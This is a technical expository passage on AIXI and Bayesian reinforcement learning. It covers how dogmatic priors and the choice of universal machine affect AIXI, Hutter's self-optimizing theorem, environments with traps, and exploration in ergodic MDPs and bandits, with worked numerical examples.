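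It follows that AIXI with some priors can score close to the minimum. Under the heading "Some AIXIs are Stupid", Leike and Hutter choose a computable policy that scores near the minimum on a given measure, and build the dogmatic prior for it. AIXI with that prior imitates the policy and gets nearly the same score.

One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure. Suppose AIXI doesn't randomise and its first action is a. Consider an environment in which a leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. If a new universal mixture gives this environment 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. A single heavily weighted trap, of the kind that made plain Pareto optimality trivial, is enough, so the argument doesn't need a dogmatic prior.

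Any computable policy is nearly optimal for some universal prior. For example, under the dogmatic prior for "do nothing", the policy of doing nothing has almost the highest possible intelligence.

Balanced Pareto optimality fails for a different reason than plain Pareto optimality. For a fixed prior, it excludes almost every policy. But the policies it excludes depend on the prior, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one universal prior to another.

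### Why prediction survives a bad machine

In algorithmic information theory, the choice of universal machine is usually harmless, because the probabilities that any two machines' mixtures assign to any string differ by at most a constant factor. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the field's resulting practice of proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

The dogmatic prior ξ′ satisfies the same kind of bound. For ε = 0.01, it gives every sequence of percepts at least 1/200 of the probability that ξ gives it. A predictor that used ξ′ instead of ξ would therefore incur at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, of extra logarithmic loss over an infinite run. But the same factor of 200 can determine whether AIXI ever deviates from π, because AIXI gets no evidence about actions it never takes.

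*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) makes the related point that arbitrarily poor decisions don't contradict the optimality of Solomonoff's method, because its error bounds are finite but can be arbitrarily large.

### The search for a natural machine

An obvious reply is that nobody would build AIXI on a machine designed to make it fail. Legg and Veness took this view in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They accepted that problematic machines exist, but expected a simple and natural one to behave sensibly. Their practical intelligence test sampled environments at random from programs for such a machine, the first and only one they tried. The results looked sensible, and minor changes to the machine made no qualitative difference.

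This is encouraging for the measure, though it comes from only one machine. It is weaker evidence about AIXI, which would have to act on the prior as well as be scored by it. On an ordinary machine, an environment that punishes departures from π should need a program about as long as one that rewards them, so the two should roughly cancel. But this has not been proved, and each bit of difference in program length doubles the relative weight of the environment with the shorter program. Hutter's conjecture of asymptotic optimality fails even with an ideal prior, because Orseau's refutation holds for every fixed prior.

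In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller made a serious attempt to define "natural" universal machines. An ordinary universal machine gives a string of a million random bits a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A bad machine could print that string if its input is 0, and otherwise drop the leading 1 and run the rest on the ordinary machine. This bad machine is also universal, and it gives the string a probability of more than 1/2. But it needs only one extra bit to emulate the ordinary machine, while the ordinary machine needs about a million to emulate it.

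Müller's idea was that unnatural machines are hard to emulate. If we feed random bits to a universal machine, and after each bit treat it as the machine it now emulates, we get a random walk among universal machines. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine, these shares would measure naturalness in a way that doesn't depend on the starting machine.

Müller proved that no such stable distribution exists. He constructs an endless chain of universal machines in which the i-th passes to the next with probability 1 − 2^(−i) and otherwise returns to an ordinary universal machine. A walk that enters the chain at the beginning has about a 29% chance of never leaving it, so the walk doesn't settle into a stable distribution. A stable distribution does exist for some restricted sets of machines, for instance if a certain word in the input always resets the machine to a chosen one,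 but it depends on the word and the chosen machine.

Müller's second argument is more general. If a set of machines has a stable distribution, then renaming all the outputs, for example by swapping 0 and 1 in every string, produces a set with an equally good distribution. Müller concludes that any attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will leave at least this ambiguity. The names matter a great deal for AIXI, because swapping rewards 0 and 1 turns an environment that always gives reward 1 into one that always gives reward 0.

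Averaging over all universal machines replaces the choice of machine with a choice of weights. Young proves that the averages formed with positive weights that a program can approximate from below are exactly the ordinary universal priors. Young calls this a partial answer to the search for natural machines, since it means that any special class of machines must exclude arbitrary weights. The theorem is about sequence prediction, but it relies on almost the same mixing step that Leike and Hutter use to build the dogmatic prior.

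### Counting the bits between machines

Hutter suggested in his 2005 book that a machine should count as reasonable if a fixed reference machine can emulate it with a short program, called a compiler. One could also require a short compiler for emulating the reference machine on the other machine. *Universal Intelligence* similarly assumes that the constant for switching between reasonable machines is small.

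Leike gives upper bounds on the sizes of these compilers for three bad priors. In the table, U is the reference machine and K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U on itself. The middle column leaves out a fixed constant.

| Prior | Bits to run the bad machine on U | Bits to run U on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) | m |
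| Gödel | K(U) + K(Peano arithmetic) | 0 |

Requiring short compilers excludes the indifference prior. For an agent that lives 1,000 steps, the second compiler may need 1,000 bits, which is more than any reasonable limit would allow. But for the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, the second compiler needs only about 7 bits, less than one character. In the other direction, a simple policy such as "do nothing" adds very little to the compiler's length. A limit strict enough to exclude the dogmatic prior would probably also exclude most ordinary differences between programming languages.

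The limit gives more protection against the worst policies. To make AIXI follow a policy worth only a millionth of the maximum, ε must be below a millionth, and the compiler grows to about 20 bits, which is still short. Mediocre policies can be enforced with an even shorter compiler.

The Gödel prior shows that changing the universal machine can cause a problem even when the compiler between the two machines has length zero. The problem affects AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, which only runs programs for which it has found a proof, within a fixed length, that they never overstate the value of their own policy. Leike's machine runs a search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard formal theory of the natural numbers, alongside every program. If the search found one, the machine would make the program report a value of 2, which is impossibly high. If Peano arithmetic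 is consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine behaves exactly like the original. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that any program never overstates its value, and AIXItl finds no program it may run. AIXI itself needs no such proofs and is unaffected.

A deeper difficulty with counting bits is that someone has to choose U. The limit excludes machines that are far from U, but if U is itself dogmatic, its neighbours will include other dogmatic machines.

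### Optimal relative to a prior

The remaining option is to accept the dependence on the prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. It specifies how an agent with a given prior should act, but it cannot show that the prior is good. Leike later wrote that this "seriously challenges" Hutter's expectation that AIXI would be universally optimal.

This relative claim is true and has some content. Judged by its own prior, AIXI could not have chosen a better policy, just as the player who said "yes" in the thirteenth round could not have chosen better on the evidence. But Hutter's description of AIXI as "unbiased" is hard to defend. *Universal Intelligence* criticises ordinary intelligence tests because their results depend on which problems they include and how they weight them. The universal measure includes every computable problem, but its results still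 depend on how those problems are weighted.

Later papers differ in how seriously they take AIXI's dependence on its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cites the dogmatic prior as a notable example of how a bad choice of prior can keep AIXI from learning to act optimally. *From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Hutter and Legg, still relies on Bayes-optimality, which it calls "the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal", and says that the prior is not arbitrary because first principles motivate it. But those principles at most favour universal priors as a class, which includes the dogmatic priors.

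The same paper concedes that the choice of machine may matter in practice. It suggests collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. This could counteract a dogmatic prior if the data contain the experience of others who departed from π and were not punished, which is evidence AIXI cannot get by following π. However, an agent trained this way starts with a prior that already contains a lot of information about our world, and its success would owe much to the people who chose the data.

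## The self-optimizing theorem: if some policy can succeed everywhere, the Bayesian one does

Balanced Pareto optimality depends on the prior because it trades losses in some environments against gains in others. The main theorem of Hutter's 2002 paper is that if a class of environments has a self-optimizing policy, the Bayes-optimal policy is also self-optimizing in that class. This guarantee, by contrast, applies to each environment separately. It holds for every prior that gives all of them a positive weight, even if the other self-optimizing policy is unknown.

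Hutter took the term "self-optimizing" from adaptive control theory, which studies controllers that adjust to an unknown system. He uses it in two senses, and the difference between them matters a great deal when an environment contains traps.

### Two versions of the property

Write the shortfall of a policy π in an environment ν as

S(π, ν) = V*(ν) − V(π, ν),

which is never negative, because no policy does better than the best one.

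In the average-reward version, the agent lives for m steps and all count equally, so its value is its average reward per step. A sequence of policies, one for each lifetime m, is self-optimizing in a class if its shortfall goes to zero in every environment of the class as m grows. Policies can start slowly and still meet this definition. Earning nothing for the first 1,000 steps lowers an agent's value by at most 0.1 in a lifetime of 10,000 steps, and by at most 0.001 in a lifetime of a million.

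With discounting, the early steps always keep their share of the total weight, so a slow start never becomes negligible. Hutter therefore considers the future value from step k on and lets k grow. This requires a sequence of policies in which the k-th policy, πₖ, takes over at step k, after some history h. The sequence is self-optimizing if, as k grows, S(πₖ, ν | h) goes to zero with probability 1 in every environment ν of the class. The probability covers only the percepts in h. "The historic actions are arbitrary", Hutter writes, so πₖ must work after any past behavior, whether the agent experimented carefully or pressed the same button a million times.

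The policies in the sequence don't have to be consistent with one another. For example, π₁₀₀ might experiment during steps 100 to 119 and then use what it has learned, while π₁₀₁ experiments during steps 101 to 120. Each may be good if the agent follows it from its starting step, but an agent that switched to the next policy at every step would experiment forever. Even when the sequence is inconsistent in this way, the theorem gives a guarantee for a single consistent policy.

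### The lemma behind both versions

Let π* be the Bayes-optimal policy and σ any rival. Hutter's lemma states that, for every environment ν in the class,

S(π*, ν) ≤ (1/w(ν)) × the sum over all ρ of w(ρ) S(σ, ρ).

In any one environment, the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall is at most the rival policy's prior-weighted average shortfall divided by that environment's prior weight.

The proof has two steps. First, shortfalls are never negative, so the single term w(ν) S(π*, ν) is at most the sum of all such terms for π*. Second, by balanced Pareto optimality, that sum is at most the same sum for σ. The best possible values V*(ρ) enter both sums identically, so this inequality reduces to V(π*, ξ) ≥ V(σ, ξ), which is true by definition. Dividing by w(ν) gives the lemma.

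If the rival's average shortfall is 0.001 and the environment has weight 0.01, the Bayes-optimal policy is within 0.1 of the best possible value there. In the example with environments A (weight 0.8) and B (weight 0.2), the policy that tries b first has shortfalls of 0.20 in A and 0 in B, a weighted average of 0.16. By the lemma, the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall in B is at most 0.16/0.2 = 0.8, and its actual shortfall is 0.45.

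The lemma is loose, and for a single rival with a fixed average shortfall it often rules out no outcome. It becomes useful when the rival's average shortfall goes to zero while w(ν) stays fixed.

### Growing lifetimes

Hutter's Theorem 4 applies the lemma to average reward. Suppose a sequence of policies, one for each lifetime m, comes within Δ(m) of the best average reward in every environment of the class. Then the Bayes-optimal policies for the same lifetimes come within Δ(m)/w(μ) of the best average reward in the true environment μ. If Δ(m) goes to zero, so does Δ(m)/w(μ), for any prior with positive weights.

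The prior still affects how long this takes. The table compares a true environment that has a 2-bit program with one that has a 10-bit program, under the weights 2^(−K). For illustration, the rival's shortfall is assumed to be 1/√m.

| Lifetime m | Rival's shortfall | Bound for Bayes, 2 bits | Bound for Bayes, 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.4 | none |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 | none |
| 100 million | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.10 |
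| 1 trillion | 0.000001 | 0.000004 | 0.001 |

In the 10-bit environment, the Bayes-optimal agent needs a lifetime about a million times as long as the rival's to guarantee the same shortfall. These are upper bounds, and the agent may do far better. But a realistic environment has many more than 10 bits, so the theorem guarantees nothing about lifetimes of practical length.

Theorem 4 also covers a rival that learns quickly in some environments and slowly in others, with no common bound Δ(m), even if the class is infinite. Some finite set of environments carries all but 0.001 of the prior weight. The environments outside this set add at most 0.001 to the average shortfall, however slowly the rival learns in them. If m is large enough, the rival's shortfall is below 0.001 in each environment in the set, so the average is below 0.002. The same argument works for any smaller number, so the theorem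 still guarantees convergence, but without a bound on its speed.

Hutter points out a weakness of this theorem. It concerns a different agent for each lifetime, each of which knows from the start how long it will live, and guarantees that an agent with a long enough lifetime does well on average. It doesn't show that a single agent improves as it ages. His Theorem 7, for discounted rewards, removes this weakness.

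### Keeping the true environment's weight above zero

After a history h, the lemma holds with the updated weights in place of the prior ones. The bound then divides by the true environment μ's updated weight, so if that weight went to zero, the bound could grow even while the rival's shortfalls shrank.

By Bayes' rule, the updated weight of μ is w(μ)μ(h)/ξ(h), where μ(h) and ξ(h) are the probabilities that the true environment and the mixture assign to the percepts so far. This weight can approach zero only if ξ(h)/μ(h) grows without limit.

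For example, suppose the next percept is 1 with probability 0.5 under the true environment μ and 0.9 under the only other environment, and both environments have weight 0.5. The mixture gives 1 a probability of 0.7. If a 1 arrives, the ratio of the mixture's probability to μ's becomes 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and the weight of μ falls to about 0.36. If a 0 arrives, the ratio becomes 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the weight of μ rises to about 0.83. Both outcomes have probability 0.5 under μ, so the expected ratio is still 1.

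The same holds at every step, and if some environments are semimeasures, the expected ratio can fall but not rise. The ratio therefore behaves like the fortune of a gambler who plays fair or unfavourable games (a martingale, in the fair case) and can never go into debt. The chance that such a gambler ever multiplies the starting fortune by 100 is at most 1 in 100, and with probability 1 the fortune settles to a finite value. So if the true environment starts with a weight of 0.01, that weight has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 0.0001, and with probability 1 it stays above some positive number forever. This is true whatever actions the agent chooses, because ξ and μ both take the actions as inputs and assign probabilities only to percepts.

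The weights of the other environments also change, but each environment either continues to fit the history, in which case the premise applies to it, or loses its weight. The rival's average shortfall therefore goes to zero while the divisor does not, so the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall in μ goes to zero with probability 1.

### Whose history counts

Leike calls this theorem "a source of great confusion" because the version in Hutter's 2005 book does not make clear which policy produced the histories. On Leike's reading, a fixed policy π generates the history in the true environment μ. If the policies πₖ come close to the best possible value on that history, the Bayes-optimal policy does too, on the same history. To find out how well AIXI does when it chooses its own actions, one has to check the premise on the histories AIXI itself generates. These are hard to characterise, so one usually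 has to check the premise for all possible actions, as Hutter notes.

The theorem doesn't cover the history that the Bayes-optimal agent produces in the earlier example, where it never tries the better action. Action a always gives reward 0.5, while b gives 0 in environment A and 1 in environment B, and the discount weights are 2^(−t). After a history that contains only a, a policy that tries b at once falls short of the optimal value by 0.25 in A and by 0 in B. Waiting one step before trying b makes the shortfalls 0.125 and 0.25, and never trying it makes them 0 and 0.5. The two shortfalls always add up to at least 0.25, however old the agent is, so no sequence of policies can bring both to zero, as the theorem's premise requires. The premise does hold after a history in which some other policy has tried b once, because the agent then knows which environment it is in, and the Bayes-optimal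 policy is optimal from then on.

Leike finds that an agent can't combine the two by following an exploring policy until the Bayes-optimal policy has learned enough to take over. The right time to switch depends on how close the Bayes-optimal policy's value is to the best value in μ, and the agent does not know μ.

### Traps and average reward

The theorem applies only if its premise holds, and in the average-reward version the premise fails for a pair of environments described by Hutter. In one, taking action 0 first gives reward 1 forever and taking action 1 first gives reward 0 forever. In the other, the rewards are swapped. Over any lifetime, a policy's shortfalls from the optimal average reward in the two environments add up to 1. They therefore can't both approach 0, so no sequence of policies is self-optimizing in this class.

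The lemma still holds but gives no useful guarantee. If E₀ has weight 0.8 and E₁ has weight 0.2, the Bayes-optimal agent takes action 0. Its average shortfall is 0.2, so the lemma allows a shortfall of up to 0.2/0.2 = 1 in E₁, which is the agent's actual shortfall there.

Leike uses the same pair to show that general reinforcement learning is not learnable in the usual sense. Regret is the total reward an agent loses by not following the best policy for its environment, and a class of environments is learnable if some algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the agent's lifetime. Here, an agent that lives for 1,000 steps loses all 1,000 units of reward in one of the environments, or an average of 500 in each if it flips a coin. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts from the same obstacle, which exists even for finite classes, and gets around it by letting the agent ask for help.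 With that change, it proves a regret bound for a finite number of environments with finitely many states.

Without help, an agent needs environments that let it recover from mistakes. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) gives a sufficient condition. If every environment in a countable class is value-stable, a single policy that runs forever can reach the best long-run average reward in all of them. Value-stable roughly means that after k steps of bad actions, an agent can recover while losing an amount of reward that grows more slowly than k.

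Being able to recover eventually is not enough. In a row of slot machines where only the first pays, an agent that has walked n machines away from it needs n unpaid steps to return. The agent can always get back, but the environment is not value-stable. It would be value-stable if a single action returned the agent to the first machine from anywhere.

Ryabko and Hutter also show that slow recovery can prevent any policy from succeeding throughout a class, even without a permanent trap. In each of their locked environments (with the rewards halved here), action a always gives reward 1/2. Action b gives 0 at first, but gives 1 once the agent has taken a at least s times and has taken b more times in a row than it has taken a in total, where s differs between environments. A policy can succeed in all the locked environments by taking a more and more often and testing b in between, because one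 of the tests must eventually work and the failed tests before it lose only a finite amount of reward.

Now add one plain environment, in which a gives a reward of 1/2 and b gives none. The policy has to keep testing, since s may always be larger than anything it has tried. At the end of each test, more than half of all its actions so far have been b, so its average reward in the plain environment repeatedly falls below 1/4, while the best possible average is 1/2. Therefore, no policy succeeds in the enlarged class.

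This failure depends on the agent living forever. An agent that knows it will live for m steps could take action a about log m times, test b once, and then stay with whichever action is better. The effect of that single test on average reward vanishes as m grows, and log m eventually exceeds any fixed s. So the enlarged class satisfies the premise of Theorem 4, which allows a different policy for each lifetime. The trap in E₀ and E₁, by contrast, prevents success under both forms of average reward.

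Ryabko and Hutter define a lower standard, the worst-case optimal value, which is the average reward that an agent can still secure after any finite sequence of actions. They find policies that reach it even in some environments where mistakes can't be undone. But in E₀ and E₁ this value is 0, because a wrong first action rules out any later reward, so every policy reaches it.

### Traps and discounted future reward

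The discounted version gives a very different result for E₀ and E₁. The first action fixes all later rewards, so an agent in the bad half gets 0 whatever it does, even if it knows the environment. Every policy's shortfall is therefore zero from step 2 on, and the class satisfies the premise of Theorem 7. Every policy is self-optimizing here, including the Bayes-optimal one and any whose first action forfeits all later reward. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, point out that a related criterion also counts an agent that enters an inescapable hell as optimal. They suspect that no theory of learning can avoid this in environments with traps.

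A closed trap is thus compatible with the discounted premise, but a trap that stays open violates it. Suppose the agent can stay, for a reward of 0.5 per step, or leave at any time. Leaving brings reward 0 forever in environment C and reward 1 forever in environment D. As long as the agent stays, C and D look the same. Take an agent that has always stayed, and let s be the share of its remaining discount weight that will still be left when its policy leaves. The policy's shortfall from the optimal value is then s/2 in C and (1 − s)/2 in D. These add up to 1/2 at every age and under every discounting, so at least one of them is always 1/4 or more, and the premise fails on this history.

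With weights of 0.8 for C and 0.2 for D, the Bayes-optimal agent produces this history. Leaving is worth 0.2 in the mixture and staying is worth 0.5, so the agent stays forever, and in D its value is always 0.5 below the optimum. It would still stay if it gave more weight to future rewards.

Yet the reckless policy that leaves at the first step has no shortfall in C or D from step 2 on, because no decisions remain. It is asymptotically optimal, meaning that its value approaches the best possible along the histories it produces itself. C and D are therefore a counterexample to the claim that the Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal whenever some policy is, and Theorem 7 does not establish that claim.

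Here the environments differ only on an action the agent has never tried. Trying every action would not make the agent safe, because an environment can also change later. Lattimore and Hutter use such a case in one of their proofs. In the familiar environment, the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. The altered environment is identical until some step T. After that, "down" gives a reward of 1 once the agent has taken it enough times in a row to use up more than a quarter of its remaining discount weight.

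With geometric discounting at 0.95, this takes six steps. Testing causes a shortfall of about 0.13 in the familiar environment, and not testing causes one of about 0.27 in the altered environment, so no policy can keep both shortfalls small. A growing horizon doesn't help, because the required run grows with it. For example, under power discounting with β = 2, an agent at step 900 would have to take "down" for about 300 steps.

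No test before step T can reveal the change. If an agent eventually stops testing, some altered environment has its T after the last test, and the premise fails on that agent's history. To rule out all altered environments, the agent would have to keep testing forever.

### The class that AIXI uses

All the environments in these examples are computable, so AIXI's class contains them. E₀ and E₁ make the theorem's premise false for average reward, and C and D, or the environments that change after some step T, do the same for discounted reward. Accordingly, when Leike and Hutter list the proposed notions of optimality, they note that self-optimizing does not apply to the class of all computable environments. Hutter had already acknowledged in his 2002 paper that some classes have no self-optimizing policies.

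The premise has to hold for every environment in the mixture, not just the true one, because the lemma averages the rival's shortfalls over all of them. An agent whose mixture contains only ergodic Markov decision processes, in which some policy keeps returning to every state, satisfies the premise if its horizon grows without limit. AIXI's mixture also includes environments with traps, so the theorem doesn't apply to AIXI even when the true environment is ergodic, as a simple bandit is. A dogmatic prior can therefore keep AIXI on the worse arm of a bandit forever without contradicting Hutter's theorem.

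## Ergodic environments, where the self-optimizing claim holds

Hutter's theorem requires a class of environments with a single policy that succeeds in all of them. The class of all computable environments has no such policy, but Hutter showed in the same 2002 paper that the smaller class of ergodic Markov decision processes has one. A Bayesian agent whose prior contains only these processes becomes optimal if it looks further and further ahead over time.

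### Environments without a point of no return

A Markov decision process (MDP) is an environment in which the probabilities of the next percept depend only on the latest observation and action. The observation is then called the state. Leike gives most Atari 2600 games as examples, provided that the agent receives the last four screens as one observation, because a single screen doesn't show which way a ball is moving. A bandit is an MDP with only one state.

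Hutter calls an MDP ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. This condition is weak, but it is enough to rule out traps. A policy that visits every state would have to enter any trap, and could then never return to the states outside it.

Leike uses "ergodic" for a stronger property, that the expected time to get from any state to any other is finite whatever policy the agent follows. He calls an MDP weakly communicating if, for each pair of states, some policy makes this time finite. When there are finitely many states, being weakly communicating is equivalent to Hutter's ergodicity. If some policy keeps visiting every state, then every state can be reached from every other. The converse holds because an agent that acts at random will keep visiting every state if each can be reached from the others.

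For example, consider an MDP with two rooms, where the agent can stay where it is or walk to the other room. An agent that always stays never sees the second room, so the MDP lacks the strong property. It has the weak one because an agent that always walks visits both rooms. If each action instead has a 10% chance of having the other's effect, every policy reaches the other room within ten steps on average, and the strong property holds too. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (2019) assumes a similar property and calls such an MDP "explorative by itself".

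That phrase applies to states, not actions. A bandit trivially has the strong property because its only state recurs at every step, yet an agent can still pull the same arm forever. Ergodicity guarantees that the agent can always recover from an experiment, but whether it experiments depends on its prior and horizon.

*Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* relates Hutter's ergodicity to a broader condition, value-stability, under which an agent can recover from k bad steps while losing an amount of reward that grows more slowly than k. Every ergodic MDP with finitely many states is value-stable, because the expected time to return to a good state is bounded, however long the agent has been going wrong.

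### Explore first, then act on the estimate

Hutter states in Theorem 8 that, for an agent that lives m steps, there is a single policy whose average reward falls short of the best possible by at most c(ν) × m^(−1/3) in every ergodic MDP ν, where c(ν) is a constant that depends on the MDP. He only outlines the proof. Legg and Hutter's later technical report, *Ergodic MDPs Admit Self-Optimising Policies* (2004), is devoted to the subject.

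Under this crude policy, the agent acts at random for the first k₀ steps and counts how often each action in each state leads to each possible next state. It then treats these frequencies as the true probabilities, computes the best policy for them and follows it from then on.

The agent can reach every state from every other, so random actions keep leading it through all of them, and the expected number of observations of each possible transition grows in proportion to k₀. The error of a frequency estimate shrinks like one over the square root of the number of observations, here 1/√k₀. Impossible transitions cause no error, because the agent never counts one. Hutter then uses the fact that similar MDPs have similar values to show that an agent acting on the estimates loses at most an amount of reward proportional to 1/√k₀ per step.

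The random phase itself lowers the average reward by at most k₀/m. The table shows both losses for a lifetime of a million steps, with all constants set to 1.

| Random steps k₀ | Loss from exploring, k₀/m | Loss from wrong estimates, 1/√k₀ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.103 |

A short phase leaves the estimates poor, and a long one uses up too much of the agent's life. The two losses are equal when k₀ = m^(2/3), and each is then m^(−1/3), which gives the theorem's rate. To cut the shortfall to a tenth, the agent needs a lifetime a thousand times as long.

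The constant c(ν) can be enormous. For example, in a corridor of ten rooms, one action might move the agent forward and the other send it back to the start. An agent that acts at random needs nine correct actions in a row to reach the last room, which takes 1,022 steps on average. With twenty rooms, it takes about a million. An Atari game can have up to 256^128 states (though most of them never occur), so a policy that must visit every state many times is useless in such a game.

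Hutter did not try to optimise the algorithm, and better ones exist. Leike cites work by Peter Auer and colleagues on an algorithm whose total loss over m steps grows like √m, apart from logarithmic factors. Over a million steps, it loses about 1,000 units of reward instead of 10,000, again with the constants set to 1. No algorithm can improve on square-root growth in the worst case. The 2019 paper gets the same rate, under its stronger assumption, with a method that never estimates the transition probabilities. But Hutter needed only some policy that succeeds, because his earlier theorem shows that the Bayes-optimal policy then succeeds too.

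### What the Bayesian agent inherits

Hutter's Corollary 1 applies to any finite or countable class of ergodic MDPs in which each MDP has a positive prior weight. As the lifetime grows, the Bayes-optimal policies, one for each lifetime, approach the best possible average reward in every MDP of the class. With discounting, a single Bayes-optimal policy approaches the best possible future value, if the discount weights meet a condition explained below.

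A countable class leaves out most ergodic MDPs, because transition probabilities can be any real numbers. This matters little in practice, because the MDPs with rational probabilities form a countable class and approximate all the others arbitrarily closely. Hutter also expects the corollary to hold for continuous families of MDPs under mild conditions.

The corollary guarantees the rate m^(−1/3) only for finite classes. By Hutter's lemma, the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall in the true environment μ is at most the prior-weighted average of the exploring policy's shortfalls, divided by w(μ). In a finite class, the weighted average of the constants c(ν) is finite, so the rate carries over. In an infinite class, this average may be infinite, as it is when the i-th MDP has weight 2^(−i) and constant 4^i. No shortfall can exceed 1, so the weighted average of the shortfalls still goes to zero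 in this example, but only about as fast as m^(−1/6). For a million steps, m^(−1/6) is 0.1, while m^(−1/3) is 0.01. An infinite class can keep the faster rate if the weights fall quickly enough to make up for the growing constants.

The Bayes-optimal agent behaves differently from the policy used to prove it self-optimizing. It has no separate phase of random actions, and it may stop testing an action early because it already has enough evidence. It also doesn't always respond to the same state in the same way, although an undiscounted or geometrically discounted agent that knew the MDP could. A mixture of MDPs is not an MDP, because the whole history affects which MDPs are likely. For example, the state in a bandit never changes, but the agent still switches arms after a run of bad rewards.

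### A horizon that grows

For the discounted version, Hutter requires that γₖ₊₁/γₖ approach 1 as k grows. Each reward then counts almost as much as the one before it, and the effective horizon grows without limit.

The exploring policy for this case ignores everything that happened before step k. It acts at random for the next Δ steps, estimates the transitions from those steps alone, and then acts on the estimates. Discarding the history would be foolish in practice, but it makes the proof work, because the self-optimizing theorem requires policies that succeed after any history, including the one the Bayes-optimal agent produces. A policy that starts from scratch meets this requirement when the environment has no traps.

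The length Δ must grow for the estimates to improve, but the random phase must take up a share of the remaining discount weight that shrinks to zero. The table shows how much of that weight falls in the next 100 steps.

| Discount weights | At step 10,000 | At step 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/k² | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| e^(−√k)/√k | 39% | 4.9% |
| 0.99^k | 63% | 63% |
| 0.95^k | 99.4% | 99.4% |

Under the first two kinds of discounting, an older agent gives up a smaller share of its future discounted reward by exploring for 100 steps, and that share eventually becomes negligible. Under geometric discounting, γₖ₊₁/γₖ is always γ, so the share is the same at every age.

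Geometric discounting also allows an environment to contain a state that is almost as bad as a trap, even though the agent can escape it. An example is a room that gives no reward and that the agent leaves with a chance of 1 in 1,000 per step, after which it can get a reward of 1 at every step. At γ = 0.9, the room's value is about 0.009, hardly more than that of hell. At γ = 0.9999, it is about 0.91. Leike notes that if the horizon is bounded, something similar to the dogmatic prior can stop a Bayesian agent from becoming optimal even when all the environments it considers are ergodic.

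According to Hutter, this was the first purely Bayesian policy that runs forever and is self-optimizing for ergodic MDPs. Some earlier policies were designed by hand, like the exploring policy above. Others were Bayesian but had a lifetime fixed in advance or used geometric discounting, which doesn't allow self-optimizing policies. To his knowledge, the discounted result was new even for bandits.

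### The arm that is never worth trying

The earlier example of an agent that never tries the better action shows what the discount condition does. Treat it as a two-armed bandit in which arm A always pays 1/2, while arm B always pays 1 with prior probability w and otherwise always pays 0. With geometric discounting, always pulling A has value 1/2, while trying B once and then keeping the better arm has value

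w × 1 + (1 − w) × γ × 1/2.

This exceeds 1/2 only if w is greater than (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is 0.091 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0099 at γ = 0.99.

Suppose w = 0.05 and γ = 0.9. Trying B is worth 0.4775, so the Bayes-optimal agent pulls A forever. If B is the good arm, the agent gets half of what it could have had. At γ = 0.99, trying B is worth about 0.52, and the agent tries it at once. But for any fixed γ below 1, the agent never tries B if w is small enough.

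If the horizon grows, waiting becomes a real option, since a failed test costs less later on. Postponing the test from step k to the next step gives up γₖ/2 if B is good. If B is bad, it saves (γₖ − γₖ₊₁)/2. So the agent should stop waiting once

w γₖ > (1 − w)(γₖ − γₖ₊₁).

This is the same threshold as before, with the ratio γₖ₊₁/γₖ in place of γ. Hutter's condition requires this ratio to approach 1, so the threshold approaches zero and the agent eventually tries B, however small w is. With weights 1/k², the threshold is 0.148 at step 10, 0.019 at step 100 and 0.002 at step 1,000. An agent with w = 0.05 pulls A for 36 steps and tries B at step 37.

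Never trying B can be sensible for an impatient agent. Leike describes a bandit in which a known arm gives a reward slightly below 1, exactly one of many other arms gives 1, and the rest give 0. If the known arm gives 0.95, there are 100 others, and γ = 0.9, searching until the agent finds the best arm has a value of only about 0.10. An agent that stays with the known arm never learns which arm is best, but it gives up at most 0.05. Its behaviour is a failure only by a standard that ignores the reward lost while learning.

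### Giving up after bad luck

Incomplete learning also happens to agents that start out willing to experiment. *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (Michael Rothschild, 1974) proves this for a shop that can charge either of two prices and doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each. Even if the shop sets its prices optimally, given its beliefs and a fixed discount rate, it has a positive chance of settling on the less profitable price for good.

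The mechanism is easy to see if arm B is random. Suppose A still gives a reward of 1/2 on every pull, while B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 if it is the good kind and 0.2 if it is the bad kind, and otherwise gives 0. The agent initially considers the two kinds equally likely. Each success multiplies the odds that B is good by 4, and each failure divides them by 4. At γ = 0.9, continuing with B is worthwhile only while these odds are above about 0.19. The agent therefore gives up on B once it has seen two more failures than successes, when the odds are 1/16.

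If B is the good kind, the chance that failures ever lead by two is also 1/16. When that happens, the agent pulls A forever and gets 0.5 per step instead of an average of 0.8. It has reasoned without error, but it no longer collects the evidence that would correct its belief. At γ = 0.99, it waits until failures lead by three, and the chance of abandoning a good arm falls to 1/64. Raising γ further can reduce this chance, but it stays above zero for any γ below 1.

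Corollary 1 rules out this outcome when the horizon grows. If B is good, an agent that pulled only A from some step on would keep a shortfall of 0.3, and by the corollary this has probability zero. The agent therefore has to return to B after a bad run, however small the odds that B is good have become.

### An ergodic world and a universal prior

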